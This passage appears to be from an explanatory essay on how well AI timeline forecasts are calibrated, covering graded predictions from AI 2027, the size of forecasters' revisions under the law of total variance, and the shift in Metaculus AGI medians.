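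The AI Futures Project has also graded the predictions in *AI 2027*. In its first 2026 update, it estimated that real events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. It later raised the estimate to 70–90%, but it had removed some old predictions and changed its methods in between. The scenario wrongly predicted some events, such as the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026. Because the scenario is a single path without a range, these grades measure its pace but can't show whether the forecasters were overconfident.

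According to thezvi, benchmark trends later accelerated in a way that Kokotajlo had given about a 4% chance. A well-calibrated forecaster should see such events about once in every 25 predictions made at those odds, and people are more likely to mention surprises than predictions that went as expected. We would need a list of all Kokotajlo's predictions to tell whether he was overconfident.

Revisions can also show that a forecaster's range is too narrow before the event happens. By the law of total variance, a forecaster's current variance should equal the variance expected to remain after new information arrives, plus the variance of the revisions that information will cause. The range is therefore too narrow if the forecast tends to move more than its stated variance allows. Lifland's median for the automated coder moved by about two years in three months. If it moved by a typical two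 years every quarter for five years, with independent revisions, the total movement would have a standard deviation of about 9 years, which would require an 80% range about 23 years wide. Lifland's range of more than 57 years is well above that, but a five-year range would be too narrow for a forecaster with similar revisions.

Some of the movement may be noise in people's judgments. One commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then withdrew the statement after examining their own numbers and said the views "aren't that stable on reflection". Such noise should also widen a forecaster's range, because it is part of the error in any single answer.

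Forecasters who use all the available information should not be able to predict which way they will revise next. Yet the Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and the survey and compute-based medians also became earlier. These methods are only partly independent, because their users see the same new models and often the same data. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of earlier arrival than Sarma and colleagues suggest in treating the methods as independent. The shared shift is consistent with the older forecasts all having underestimated how quickly AI would improve, an error that the spread of their medians at the time could not have revealed.
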